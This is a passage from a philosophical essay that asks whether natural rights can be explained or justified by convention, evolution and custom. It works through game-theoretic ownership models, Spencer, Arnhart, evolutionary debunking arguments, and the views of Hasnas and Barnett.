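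Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are stronger or value the place more. Kokko and her colleagues reply that most researchers count only fights, and so miss the intruders who see an owner and leave. One study of cichlid fish left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. Kokko and her colleagues think differences in strength may reinforce an existing convention of respecting owners. This is possible, but evidence from the wild gives little support to the idea that intruders retreat because of ownership alone. The difference matters for rights because an owner who wins by being stronger has no protection against someone stronger still.

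### Sugden on how conventions become moral

People can learn a convention in a few weeks, and they can talk about it, so the behavior of butterflies does not establish what people do. Sugden (2005), in *Property*, asks whether self-interested people without any law could develop self-enforcing rules of property. Since many rules would prevent fights, he also has to explain why some catch on and others don't. He thinks people notice some connections between persons and things more readily than others. A rule that many people think of independently has an early advantage, and once they are used to it, they extend it to similar cases.

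Physical possession is one such connection, but it can't settle a dispute over something nobody possesses. Sugden's *Possession* (2005) gives the example of the oil and gas under the North Sea, which no country possessed when explorers found them. The surrounding countries could have done one another great harm. For neighbours that could not agree on another boundary, the Geneva Convention of 1958 offered the simple rule of drawing it equally far from both coasts. Each country then gets the seabed closest to it. Everyone can measure closeness on a map, although it doesn't show that a country needs or deserves the oil.

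Sugden also explains why people come to think they *ought* to follow such rules. In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (2005), he gives two conditions under which a rule is likely to acquire moral force. Nearly everyone in the community must follow it, and anyone who follows it must benefit when the people she deals with follow it too. She comes to count on their cooperation and resents those who withhold it. Bystanders take her side because a person who breaks the rule with her may also break it with them.

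The owner rule meets the second condition only in part. With Skyrms's payoffs, someone who follows it gets 2.5 when she meets another follower, 0.5 when she meets a constant fighter, and 3 when she meets a constant yielder. So she has good reason to resent an intruder who fights, but no reason to resent an owner who gives way. We would therefore expect people to condemn intruders who won't leave, but not owners who let them stay. Property rights have the same structure, because others have a duty to keep out but the owner is free to invite them in.

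Sugden derives a lot from premises that mention no rights. But neither condition requires the rule to be fair or even useful on the whole, and his argument so far is about which rules people will regard as binding.

### Friedman on boundaries

The American economist David Friedman thinks that people defend their rights much as a robin defends its territory. In his *A Positive Account of Rights*, a neighbour tells you that he is tired of taking his rubbish to the dump and will throw it over your fence unless you pay him five dollars a week. Clearing it up would cost you ten or twenty dollars' worth of effort a week, and making the authorities stop him would cost even more. Friedman predicts that you will refuse and, if necessary, spend far more than five dollars a week fighting him, because if you paid, he and others could always think of something else to charge you for.

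The neighbour might announce that he too will insist on his terms at any cost. Friedman says you won't believe him. Five dollars is no more natural a stopping point than four or six, but paying nothing is unique. Economists call such an outcome a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling. People can settle on it because each expects the other to see that it stands out.

In an earlier article, *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), Friedman uses the idea to show how two farmers could leave Hobbes's state of nature. If they are about equally strong and a stream runs between their farms, they will probably accept it as the boundary, and neither will pay the other tribute. Once they have a boundary, they can also make deals. Suppose one farmer cuts down a tree for the other in return for a promised bushel of apples, and the other doesn't hand them over. The first farmer's threat to damage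 the orchard is more believable than it would have been before the deal, because both know what would settle the dispute.

Friedman holds that a person's rights are whatever she or others are successfully committed to defend. In medieval Iceland, a man had a right not to be killed because his relatives would take violent revenge on a killer who refused to pay compensation. Friedman describes his account as "both amoral and alegal", and he thinks a contract based on threats creates no more moral obligation than a protection racket.

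Friedman explains well why peace doesn't require a ruler, but his explanation works only where people see the same boundaries. If Faye fences off the meadow where Erik has always picked berries, both feel like the owner, Faye because of her fence and Erik because of his past use. They are like two butterflies that have both settled in the same sunspot. Friedman accepts this limit and expects violence to be especially likely where different cultures meet.

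The method also produces some rules more easily than others. Nineteenth-century whalers had effective rules about who owned a whale that one ship harpooned and another brought in, since any two captains could gain by agreeing on such a rule. A limit on the total catch would have helped only if nearly all whalers had kept to it. They never developed such a limit, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

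### What if some people never own anything?

The calculation for the owner rule assumed that everyone is an owner half the time. Suppose Faye owns nothing, so she is always the intruder. She gets 1 in each encounter if she yields and 0 if she fights, so she yields, and the rule remains stable. But she would be better off if nobody followed any rule, because she would average 4/3 in the original mixture of fighters and yielders, and she can't bring that mixture back by herself.

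A rule can also ignore ownership. In *Focal Coordination and Language in Human Evolution*, Myerson (2024) compares pecking orders, in which the higher-ranking animal wins whatever the prize is, with rules that favour whoever has the longer connection with a thing. Both prevent fights, but in a strict pecking order the top animal always gets 4 and the bottom one always gets 1. Language lets people coordinate on subtler rules, such as taking turns, but it could equally help them coordinate on slavery. If the town's five slaves expect a beating whenever they resist, and the other ninety-five people expect them to obey, nobody gains by behaving differently.

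Some models do favour equality. In one that Skyrms describes, two people each demand a third, a half or two thirds of something, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If they can exchange signals first, even ones with no fixed meaning, a population is much more likely to end up with equal shares. The economist Ken Binmore, whose work Skyrms also mentions, argues that people who deal with one another repeatedly are in effect bargaining, and that a sense of fairness evolved to help them settle on one of the many possible outcomes. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) presents a model in which respect for possession breaks down when one side has far more than the other.

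These results may help explain why people so often split things equally. But in each of them the parties start with similar power, which the five slaves lack.

Gaus (2011), in *The Property Equilibrium in a Liberal Social Order*, adds a moral test. He complains that philosophers have claimed to prove the justice of every system of property from unregulated markets to extreme equality. Rather than add another proof, he asks whether the rules people already live by belong to the "optimal eligible set" of rules acceptable to all. Roughly, a rule is eligible if everyone has reason to prefer it to having no rule, and optimal if no other eligible rule would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Many rules can pass this test. Which one a society follows depends on its history, and people then have reason to keep to it because the others do.

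A rule under which Faye is always the intruder fails the test, since she gets 1, less than the 4/3 she would get without a rule. But a rule that makes her the owner in just one of every eight encounters with Erik passes, because she then averages 1.375. He averages 3.625, and any rule that gave her more would give him less. So by these payoffs alone, a very unequal rule is both eligible and optimal.

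Gaus can answer that people judge rules by their values as well as their interests, and that Faye may reject this rule as unjust. Her verdict then depends on the moral beliefs she starts with, which may include a belief in rights. It is also unclear why a rule must be acceptable to everyone. The ninety-five can keep a stable peace without consulting the slaves. If they owe each slave a rule that she has reason to accept, the test already contains something like Forst's right to justification.

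### Does anyone wrong the owner?

A butterfly that refuses to leave a sunspot another butterfly already occupies does not wrong the owner. People also have a convention of deferring to owners, and they may find it useful and feel strongly about it. But this does not show that someone who breaks the convention wrongs the owner.

One difficulty is that the model protects whoever is in possession. *Much of the "Economics of Property Rights" Devalues Property and Legal Rights* argues that economists confuse possession, which is control over a thing, with property, which involves legally recognised rights. Moral rights also differ from possession. When Davies removed a butterfly from its sunspot, the next male to arrive became the owner. But if somebody locks Faye in a cellar and Erik moves into her house, most people would say that the house is still hers. Human conventions usually include rules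 about returning stolen things, but "fight as owner, yield as intruder" doesn't explain those rules unless we already know who the real owner is.

Friedman bases rights over the body on the fact that I can move my arm just by deciding to, while you would have to use force or threats to make it move. He calls my body my "natural property" in this sense, and thinks that rules which leave each person in charge of her own body are common partly because they are easy to enforce. But this is a claim about control, and a patient under anaesthetic can't control anything. A surgeon could take her organs without a struggle, and if nobody would ever find out, no relatives would seek revenge and no other surgeon would copy him.

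Conventions can still help create duties when we combine them with a moral premise. Suppose it is wrong to upset arrangements that people have built their lives around. The convention then determines which acts do this, so it can settle questions that human nature leaves open, such as whether a group owns land together or each family owns a plot. I think this is the most useful idea a believer in natural rights could take from Hume. But the duty comes from the moral premise, which contains a right if it says that we owe it to each person not to upset her plans. If it says only that insecurity makes people unhappy, the argument is the same as Mill's.

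Skyrms doesn't claim that his models justify anything. He writes that an evolutionary theory of the social contract does not tell us what we ought to do or agree to, and that, "all pretense aside", the traditional theories don't either. He points out that a leading theorist and a colleague down the hall may derive different contracts, while each insists that every reasonable person would agree with him.

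He is right about his own models, but I think he dismisses the others too quickly. Two theorists can disagree even though one has the better argument. When Scanlon compares what a slave loses under slavery with what a slaveholder would lose without it, he gives the slaveholder a reason to free the slave, whether or not slavery is stable.

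## Can evolution justify rights, or only explain why people believe in them?

Skyrms does not expect to learn from evolution what people ought to do. But the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought that the conditions of life itself require people to respect one another's rights. He tried to prove this twice, first from happiness and forty years later from evolution.

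### Spencer's argument from happiness

Spencer, in *Social Statics* (1851), begins with the belief that God wants people to be happy. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. People are happy when they exercise their faculties, by which he means all the powers of their bodies and minds.
2. So God wants people to exercise their faculties, and it is their duty to do so.
3. They cannot do this without freedom.
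4. So God intends them to have freedom, which means that they have a right to it.
5. Everyone has faculties, so everyone has this right. Since people get in one another's way, each person's freedom has to end where it would interfere with the same freedom of others.

Spencer called the conclusion the law of equal freedom, and he derived rights to life, property and free speech from it.

The fourth step doesn't follow. If Faye stops Erik from exercising his faculties, she frustrates God's plan, but her duty may be to God alone, just as the duty not to injure the king's soldier was to the king. The fifth step assumes everyone should get an equal share of freedom. Spencer says there is no other course, but a God who wanted the greatest total happiness might prefer the town with five slaves if the other ninety-five people gained enough.

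Spencer also has an argument that doesn't rely on duties to God. Everyone can be completely happy only if each person's happiness takes away nothing that others need for theirs. This is true almost by definition. But Spencer admits that people still have some of the desires that suited their predatory ancestors, and he expects them to lose these only gradually. Until they do, a condition for perfect happiness is a poor guide to the best that imperfect people can achieve. Perfect drivers would need no speed limits, but that is no reason to abolish them today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick made a similar objection.

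### Evolution takes God's place

Spencer later removed God from the argument in *The Principles of Ethics*. In the part on justice, which he finished in 1891, he starts by supposing that the preservation of a species is desirable. If it is, its young must get the most help when they can do the least for themselves, or they will die. Its adults must each bear the good and bad results of their own nature and conduct, or the less capable will multiply at the expense of the more capable. And if the animals live in groups, each must leave the others room to do the same, or none of them would gain by staying together. Spencer reports that when a pair of rooks stole sticks from neighbouring nests, the other rooks pulled the pair's nest to pieces.

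Humans gain more from cooperation than other animals do, so Spencer thinks they have to observe these limits more strictly. He concludes that everyone may do as they like, provided they don't infringe anyone else's equal freedom. Particular rights, such as the rights to physical integrity and free movement, follow from this law.

This conclusion is much stronger than the premises. Group life requires only that members don't harm one another so much that they would do better apart. Spencer himself says that social animals must not impede one another "in any large measure". Societies with slaves or serfs can meet that condition for centuries.

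Equality alone doesn't produce a right against assault either. If Erik hits Faye and lets her hit him back, both are equally free. Spencer answers that his law is meant to set a boundary that nobody crosses, because the ultimate aim is the greatest happiness. That is reasonable, but then happiness explains why people have the right, and the argument becomes a version of Mill's.

In the transplant case, Spencer's premises seem to support the killing. He says that sacrificing some members of a species is justified when this better maintains its numbers, and killing the healthy person leaves four more people alive. Among humans, he allowed such sacrifices only in defensive war, but the aim of preserving the species doesn't explain this limit. He could reply that adults ought to bear the results of their own natures, so the five patients must accept their failing organs. But suppose the five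 are strong young people who ate contaminated food through no fault of their own, and the only possible donor is a frail man who can no longer support himself. Preserving the species would then be a reason for the surgeon to kill him.

Spencer does better on the question of whom a killer wrongs. In early Europe, he says, a killer paid compensation to the victim's family, and the price depended on the victim's rank. Later the king took a share, because he had lost a subject. Anyone who killed another man's slave owed only the slave's market value. People slowly came to think of murder as mainly a wrong to the victim. Spencer regards this as progress towards the truth, and most people would agree. But societies that held the older views also survived, so survival can't be what makes the newer view correct.

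### Was Spencer a utilitarian?

G. E. Moore accused Spencer of confusing what is good with what survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reading and points out that Spencer denied that the fittest are always the best. It classes him as a utilitarian who used evolution mainly to explain how people develop a sense of justice.

In 1863 Spencer wrote to Mill that happiness was the ultimate end but people should not aim at it directly. He thought the task of moral science was to work out which kinds of action "necessarily tend to produce happiness", and that people should then follow these laws without estimating the results each time. Such laws would give the healthy person a stronger right than Mill offered, since no gain in a particular case could override it. Mill replied that he couldn't accept any such principles as necessary, or their practical conclusions as free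 of exceptions.

Mill had the stronger argument in this exchange. Spencer's position required that obeying a rule against killing patients promote happiness in every case, at least in the long run, and it is hard to see what law of life guarantees this when a killing would stay secret.

The evolutionary part of the theory relies on Spencer's belief that children can inherit habits their parents acquired, which biologists no longer accept as an account of how instincts evolve. Bragues, in *Herbert Spencer's Principle of Equal Freedom*, thinks the derivation can survive this objection but fails because it favours the self-interested drives behind human evolution. He is probably right that the biology is not the main problem, because natural selection could also have produced a sense of justice, but Spencer would still have to show that people should trust that sense.

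### Arnhart's twenty desires

The American political scientist Larry Arnhart uses modern biology to defend Locke. His book *Darwinian Natural Right* (1998) argues that at least twenty desires are found in every human society because they are rooted in human biology. Mises Review (2005) gives "a complete life", "parental care" and "social status" as examples. Arnhart holds that the good is the desirable, so one can judge a society by how well it satisfies these desires. *Ten Principles of Darwinian Lockean Liberalism* (Arnhart, 2025) adds that people need rights to life, liberty and property to satisfy these desires.

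He supports this with evidence about hunter-gatherers, who he thinks live much as people did in Locke's state of nature. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found that among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, no adult may tell another what to do, and anyone may punish people who break the group's norms. Arnhart infers that human brains evolved to favour equal liberty. As evidence that the way of life of the San peoples, who include the Ju/'hoansi, is ancient, he cites tools and ornaments from a South African cave that are about 44,000 years old and closely resemble theirs. But we can learn little from similar tools about whether their makers dominated one another.

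Arnhart also thinks that self-ownership has a basis in the brain. Some stroke patients temporarily deny that their left arm belongs to them, although they can see that it is attached. In the rubber hand illusion, healthy people come to feel that an artificial hand is their own. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont explains both by hypothesizing that the brain contains a map of the body that motivates people to protect whatever is on it.

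This may well explain why Faye protects her arm, but it doesn't explain why Erik should leave it alone. Slaveholders have the same kind of brain as slaves. The feeling of ownership also doesn't always match the right. A stroke patient who insists that his arm isn't his still has a right not to have it cut off, and a person who feels that a rubber hand is hers has no claim to it.

Arnhart expects many philosophers to accuse him of moving from what people desire to what they ought to do. In *Moving from "Is" to "Ought"*, Arnhart (2008) replies that nobody has merely factual desires. He argues that people desire things because they judge them truly desirable, so when they discover a mistake they already have a motive to correct it. He calls the move from facts to values psychological rather than logical. An anonymous reader of his blog objected that people also want to cheat on their partners,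 make war and wield power unjustly, and asked what standard Arnhart had used to choose his twenty desires.

If he leaves out a desire to dominate because satisfying it makes other people miserable, he is relying on a concern for everyone's happiness that doesn't come from the desire itself. If a slaveholder satisfies more of his own natural desires by keeping slaves, the claim that the good is the desirable gives him no reason to stop.

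The economist Herbert Gintis objected in Cato Unbound's *Reflections on Arnhart's Darwinian Liberalism* (2010) that universal human traits don't point to a single form of society, since people have lived in many kinds and defended them. Arnhart answered in Cato Unbound's *Defending Darwinian Liberalism* (2010) that free societies are new but succeed because they satisfy evolved desires. He may be right, but he is arguing from good results, as Mill did, with a list of desires in place of happiness. The town with five slaves is as much of a problem for his argument as for Mill's.

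Others have tried different biological premises. The Philosopher's *Searching for Individual Rights* (2009) argues that we should recognise Lockean rights because inventive people who are secure in their persons and property keep producing the cultural adaptations that the species needs to survive. At most this is a reason to protect inventive people, and it doesn't explain why a dying infant has a right to life. The American legal scholar Edwin Scott Fruehwald has traced legal rights to behaviour, such as returning favours, that evolved because it helped people live in groups. This could explain why so many legal systems forbid killing and theft, but wouldn't justify those laws, since people also evolved to favour their relatives, and a judge who does so acts wrongly.

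### Possession in the laboratory

Researchers can test whether people naturally respect possession, whatever evolution justifies. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (2011), DeScioli and Wilson built a virtual world in which participants controlled figures that could gather food, which was worth real money, and fight over it. Each world had ten participants, according to *Mine and Thine*, a working paper on the same study. The food grew evenly across the world in one condition and in patches in the other.

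The figure that arrived first was more likely to win a fight when the food was in patches, but not when it was spread evenly and damaging fights were rare. So people seem to adopt the owner-wins rule where they need it to avoid fighting, rather than follow it as a fixed instinct. This fits Hume's account of property better than Locke's.

How someone came to possess a thing also matters. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) reports on a laboratory hawk–dove game that varied how one player gained possession. Players coordinated best when the possessor had earned it. When possession did help them coordinate, they always settled on the rule that the owner wins, never on the reverse rule that the owner yields. The two rules are equally stable in theory, so people apparently come to the laboratory with some sense of who ought to keep a thing.

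Strength still matters, however, whereas a natural right is supposed to protect weak people as much as strong ones. In the experiment reported in *Territory in the State of Nature*, equally strong players kept their territories more separate than the economic model predicted. When the resources were unequal, weaker players chose ranges that lay more inside other players' ranges than the model predicted.

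### Children and ownership

Adults in a laboratory have had years to learn their society's rules, so psychologists also study small children. In 2011 Federico Rossano, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello reported an experiment in which someone took an object or tried to throw it away. The object belonged to that person, to the child or to somebody else. Both two- and three-year-olds often protested when the object was their own. Only the three-year-olds also protested more when it belonged to a third person than when it belonged to the person taking it or throwing it away.

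A two-year-old who shouts when somebody takes her hat may only want the hat. A three-year-old who objects on someone else's behalf seems to apply a rule that protects others too, which is closer to a belief in rights. But by three a child has heard "that's not yours" many times and may have learned the rule that way.

Comparing cultures helps separate what children learn from what they would think anywhere. Philippe Rochat and colleagues showed 176 children, aged three and five, two dolls quarrelling over an object, and asked which doll should have it. The children came from seven very different communities on three continents. In all of them, children chose most consistently when one doll had made the object, and less consistently when one had touched it first. Splitting the object in half was common among children in China but almost unknown in Vanuatu.

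These results suggest that some ideas about ownership develop easily almost everywhere, but that culture affects how people apply them. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has proposed that two mental systems produce these ideas. One deals with competition over resources, as in many other animals, and the other with cooperation for mutual benefit. On his account, people don't need a theory of property to feel that a seat on the bus is somebody's, or that a person has unfairly lost her place in a queue.

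Little of this bears on the surgeon. In DeScioli and Wilson's virtual world, attacking another figure was one of the available moves, so their results concern who keeps the food, not whether people may hurt one another. The evidence closest to a general right against harm comes from a 1981 study in which the psychologist Judith Smetana asked nursery-school children about different kinds of bad behaviour. They tended to think that hitting another child would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but they were more willing to accept leaving the rug at story time if no rule forbade it.

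So small children think some acts are wrong even if no rule forbids them, and this independence from rules is part of what people mean by a natural right. But the study doesn't show that the belief is innate, and a child can think hitting is wrong without thinking that the duty not to hit is owed to the child who gets hit.

### The missing premise

Suppose future research removes these doubts, and it turns out that evolution has given nearly everyone a strong feeling that the surgeon would wrong the healthy person by killing her. The argument for a right would be:

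1. People evolved to feel that such a killing wrongs the victim.
2. So such a killing wrongs the victim.

David Hume complained that writers on morality pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how, and this argument does the same. People may also have evolved to distrust strangers and to feel that their own group deserves better treatment, but that alone doesn't show that strangers deserve worse treatment.

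The argument becomes valid if one adds that human flourishing is good, that people flourish when they act on this feeling, and that they ought to do whatever makes them flourish. But these premises are about welfare, and evolution is now only evidence about what makes people happy. So the surgeon can defend killing one patient on the grounds that five others would flourish.

One could say instead that stable norms are useful, and that norms are more stable when they agree with people's natural feelings. Lawmakers have reason to consider this, since a law that forbade parents to favour their own children would be very hard to enforce. But slavery has also been stable, and a secret killing wouldn't make any norm less stable.

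The remaining possibility is that people's moral intuitions are reliable. If so, they would support the right directly, as a duty to the healthy person that doesn't depend on totals. But they wouldn't explain the right, just as a reliable thermometer is evidence that a room is warm but doesn't make it warm. Reliable intuitions could at most show that people have natural rights, and those rights might still be foundational.

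Spencer tried to show that such intuitions are reliable. He argued that beliefs which nearly everyone holds without evidence must come from the experience of countless ancestors. His example was the belief that two straight lines can't enclose a space. Nobody has followed two lines to infinity to check, but Spencer held that generations of dealing with roughly straight objects had shaped human brains so that people can't imagine anything else. He thought the belief in equal freedom had a similar origin, though he admitted that moral intuitions are vaguer and need more testing.

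Einstein's theory of gravity undermines his example. According to the theory, two rays of light from a distant star can pass on either side of a galaxy and meet again, although each follows the straightest possible path. The old intuition was useful because it is very nearly true over the distances of daily life.

A more important difference is in what the ancestors experienced. They bumped into straight objects, and these objects affected their beliefs. Spencer says people acquired the idea of justice by finding that certain actions made others resentful. If so, the idea is good evidence of what people resent, but it would take another argument to show that their resentment is justified.

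### Street and Joyce on the origins of moral belief

Some philosophers think evolution gives people a reason to distrust their moral beliefs. Darwin remarked that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They would presumably be as sure of this duty as people are about the surgeon.

In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street turned this kind of worry into a dilemma for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. Natural selection has had a large influence on what people value, and that influence either was or wasn't related to the moral truth.

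If natural selection didn't push people's values toward moral truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those values turned out to be correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If selection did push values toward moral truths, realists have to say that people who grasped those truths had more surviving children because they grasped them. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to. Beliefs about tigers are different. Failing to notice a tiger is dangerous only if there is one, so an explanation of why people notice tigers has to mention tigers. An explanation of why people believe in rights doesn't seem to require that any rights exist.

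Richard Joyce reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality*, published in the same year. He imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that you believed this only because of the pill, you should stop being confident of it until you had looked for evidence. The belief is true, but you would have no good reason to hold it. Joyce thinks that people are in the same position with their beliefs about moral obligations.

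Street concludes that realism is false, but that people still have reasons, which depend on what they already value. This avoids the coincidence but fits poorly with natural rights. If the surgeon valued only the number of lives saved, and did so consistently, it is hard to see what reason she would have, on this view, to spare the healthy person. Most people who believe in natural rights think the surgeon's duty doesn't depend on what she values.

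### Does welfare escape?

These arguments apply to utilitarianism as well as to rights, though utilitarians may welcome them if they think that feelings about rights are instincts and that concern for welfare is rational. Evolution can explain the belief that suffering is bad at least as easily as the belief that killing violates a right. Animals that didn't mind injuries would have died young, and parents who didn't mind their children's pain would have left fewer descendants. If such an explanation is enough to discredit the right to life, it also discredits the premise that the five patients' deaths would be bad.

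Spencer had made a similar point against the utilitarians of his day. They sneered at beliefs that rested only on intuition, but they could cite no observations showing that happiness is what people ought to pursue, or that one person's happiness counts as much as another's. In his view, they relied on more intuitions than he did.

One reply is Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's 2012 argument that evolution would lead people to care about relatives and useful partners, but not about every stranger equally. They think the belief that everyone's good matters equally comes from reason instead. But a believer in universal rights can make the same argument. Evolution doesn't obviously explain why a person should think that a stranger on another continent has as strong a right to life as her own sister. If a belief's impartiality is evidence that it comes from reason, this supports equal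 rights as well as equal concern for welfare.

A utilitarian could add that people know pain is bad because they feel it. This is the best reason to treat welfare differently, and it has some force. But the surgeon can know only that her own pain is bad this way. She doesn't feel the patients' pain, or feel that she should add up six people's interests and choose the largest total. She needs a separate argument or intuition for that step.

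### How realists reply

Some realists accept that evolution didn't select moral beliefs for being true, but think that it led people to true ones anyway. David Enoch, for example, assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, so their values will tend to agree with the moral truth, and this agreement isn't a coincidence.

Erik Wielenberg has applied the idea to rights. He suggests that any creature with certain mental abilities has rights. A creature needs those same abilities to believe that it has rights, so any creature that believes this is correct. The belief and the right go together because both depend on these abilities, although neither causes the other.

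This argument is clever, but it assumes that creatures with these abilities have rights, which a sceptic doubts. Wielenberg can answer that nobody can justify any large class of beliefs without using some of them. People can't show that their eyes are reliable, for instance, without looking at things. That is a fair answer to someone who demands proof without assumptions, and it allows a person who already believes in rights to keep believing in them, but it doesn't give Bentham a reason to start. The argument also doesn't show that infants have rights, because they have neither the belief nor the abilities.

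Other realists reply that the debunkers exaggerate how far evolution controls what people think. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they used to discover things, such as advanced mathematics, that had made no difference to their ancestors' survival. Perhaps they also used it in ethics, when they criticised slavery and blood feuds that their societies had long accepted. The comparison with mathematics gives realists some support, but mathematicians can check one another's proofs and usually come to agree, while people who reason carefully about the transplant case still reach opposite conclusions.

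### Mahlmann on what evolution leaves open

The legal philosopher Matthias Mahlmann thinks that evolution is compatible with universal human rights. His chapter *Where Did It All Come From?* (2023) partly replies to theorists who hold that natural selection could not have produced a generous or egalitarian morality, because generous individuals would have left fewer descendants. Mahlmann objects that these theorists infer what human morality contains from their theory, reasoning that evolution can produce only egoists, so people must really be egoists. He compares this to denying that gravity exists because a theory in which objects act only by touching can't explain it. He thinks researchers should first look at how people actually make moral judgments, and then ask what sort of evolution could have led to that.

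Mahlmann also doubts that morality is just a tool for cooperation. Bees cooperate, and so did people in slaveholding empires. An authoritarian chain of command may organise a group very efficiently, and a sense of justice often interferes with it. People have torn their societies apart over justice, which is hard to understand if morality exists to hold groups together. An evolutionary theorist could reply that a trait can be useful on average and still cause conflict, just as the immune system protects people but also causes allergies. But he is right that morality's usefulness for cooperation doesn't explain why people came to believe in equal rights in particular.

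His evidence for a specifically human morality includes experiments with great apes. Apes sometimes help others when they give up little by doing so, but researchers have found no sign that they care about fairness in versions of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other can reject the offer. Humans can also reflect on their own feelings and criticise them. Mahlmann notes that people living in caves 60,000 years ago probably didn't work on differential equations, yet their descendants can solve them. Similarly, early humans' life in small bands doesn't show that their descendants can't understand or accept rights that belong to everyone.

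This is a good reply to anyone who says that universal rights go against human nature. It shows that people can believe in such rights, but people can also believe in things that don't exist, such as witches. In *Mind and Rights*, Mahlmann (2023) separates explanations of why people came to believe in human rights from reasons for thinking the rights legitimate, and acknowledges that the causes, including evolutionary ones, have no bearing on the justification.

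This is convincing as a claim about what makes rights legitimate. Mahlmann gives the example of Jews under the Nazis, whose right to life existed even though many people around them denied it. Explaining how those people came to deny the right could not have cancelled it. But the causes of a belief can affect how confident someone should be in it. If a surgeon learned that she believed in a patient's right to life only because of something like Joyce's pill, she would need to look for a better reason to believe in it, which the history of her belief would not supply.

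## Are rights that depend on social practice still natural?

The American legal scholar John Hasnas thinks that people without a government acquire rights through custom. Customs can change much faster than instincts. When one village finds a good way to settle quarrels, its neighbours can copy it within a few years. Rights acquired this way would exist before law but not before custom, so it isn't obvious that they are natural.

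### Rights as solutions to disputes

Hasnas (2005), in *Toward a Theory of Empirical Natural Rights*, calls rights that depend on social practice "empirical natural rights". Unlike Locke's people, who have rights from the start, Hasnas's people develop theirs by trial and error. In his description, which the Philosopher quotes, people try various ways of coping with the problems of life without a government. They abandon those that fail and copy those that work, until the successful ones become general practice. The practice settles what people owe one another and, by implication, what each is free to do. In time they come to think of this freedom as their right.

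Much of Hasnas's evidence comes from medieval England. *Hobbes Without the Sovereign*, the Claremont Review of Books' review of his 2024 book *Common Law Liberalism*, summarises the history. When the Romans withdrew, they left Britain without a central government. People began to pay compensation for injuries, and even for murder, to prevent wars between clans, and criminal law developed from these payments. Property law grew out of disputes over who should inherit land, and commercial law out of the practices of merchants who traded between countries. Tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, took shape last. Hasnas thinks the rights that emerge from such processes together come close to Locke's rights to life, liberty and property.

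The king's judges sat in England's common law courts. Hasnas concedes this, but points out that rival courts competed for fees and had to satisfy the people who used them. That competition may have kept the judges close to custom, but because they were the king's judges, the later common law is weak evidence about life without a government. The payments that replaced feuds are better evidence. They also fit the definition of a claim-right, if the killer owed the money to the victim's family.

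The resemblance to Locke is weakest for property. According to Morriss (2025), in *Return to the Common Law?*, Hasnas's examples include local communities that restricted access to resources, which sounds more like shared control than private ownership. Hasnas also cites fishermen in the Philippines who, with a biologist's help, found a way to stop overfishing seahorses. *The State of Nature Prehistory and Mythmaking* (2024) rejects the claim that private ownership develops naturally but communal and collective systems do not.

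The rights also have many exceptions. Reason's *Libertarianism From the Ground Up* describes a 1908 Vermont case in which a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock. The dock's owner cut the boat loose, it was wrecked, and the family sued him and won. The reviewer concludes that Hasnas's theory is closer to Hume than to Locke. But a right can have exceptions and still be a right, like Ben's right to have his plants watered.

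Inequality is a bigger problem. As Spencer noted, the price of a killing in early Europe depended on the victim's rank. The Philosopher points out that Hasnas doesn't discuss equality, and suggests that any clan claiming to be superior would have caused conflict, so equal respect promotes peace. This is plausible for clans that can fight back, but nobody has to compensate a slave's relatives to keep the peace if they are slaves too.

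### Is peace enough?

So far, this account explains only how people come to believe they have rights. To justify the rights, Hasnas argues that respecting them produces social peace, which has instrumental moral value whatever one thinks is good in itself. A monk, a merchant and a utilitarian want different things, but each can pursue them better without fear of being murdered. Unlike Mill, Hasnas therefore doesn't have to settle what is ultimately good.

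Peace can be useful for nearly every purpose without being more important than all of them. Someone who hides runaway slaves disturbs the peace of a slaveholding society, and most people would say she is right to do so. Morriss gives a more recent example, in which Alabama officials in the early 1960s used ordinary defamation law against people who had signed an advertisement criticising how officials treated civil rights campaigners. The US Supreme Court stopped them in 1964. Hasnas thinks the court's decision was wrong, because defamation law is supposed to restrain debate. Morriss replies that Hasnas should have dealt with the officials' abuse of that law. There might well have been more peace if the campaigners had kept quiet.

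The argument also gives the surgeon no reason to spare the healthy person if the killing stays secret and so provokes no conflict. And if rights are solutions that people have already found, then a neighbour who committed murder before anyone had found a solution violated no right.

### Can a natural right be derivative?

Hasnas's earlier essay *Are There Derivative Natural Rights?* raises a more general question, which he admits sounds odd. Most people think of natural rights as absolute protections that come directly from God or human nature. Few theorists believe in such rights, and nearly all of them would say that natural rights, if there were any, would be morally fundamental.

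A right can be natural even if something deeper explains it, just as a river is natural even though rainfall explains it. Customs are harder to classify because people make them without designing them, much as walkers wear a footpath across a field. If the field has only one dry route, almost any group of walkers will make the same path, so it seems fair to call the route natural. If there are ten, the path depends mostly on who walked there first.

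By this standard, a rule against killing one's neighbours is a good candidate for a natural right, since people can hardly live together without one, but a rule that the eldest child inherits the farm is not. Hasnas's history doesn't separate the two kinds of rule, because both could settle disputes. Separating them requires an argument about which rules people cannot do without.

### Barnett's comparison with engineering

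Randy Barnett, another American legal scholar, offers such an argument. Barnett (1997), in *A Law Professor's Guide to Natural Law and Natural Rights*, starts with buildings. Given that gravity pulls on a building, if we want people to be able to live in it, then we have to make its foundations, walls and roof strong enough. Engineers formulate this principle, but they don't make it true, and no government can repeal it. Barnett thinks that the principles of society have the same form:

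1. Given: people know a lot about their own circumstances and little about other people's. They favour themselves and those they love, and resources are scarce.
2. If: they want to survive and to pursue happiness, peace and prosperity while living together.
3. Then: their laws must respect certain rights, including rights to own property, make contracts, defend themselves and receive restitution.

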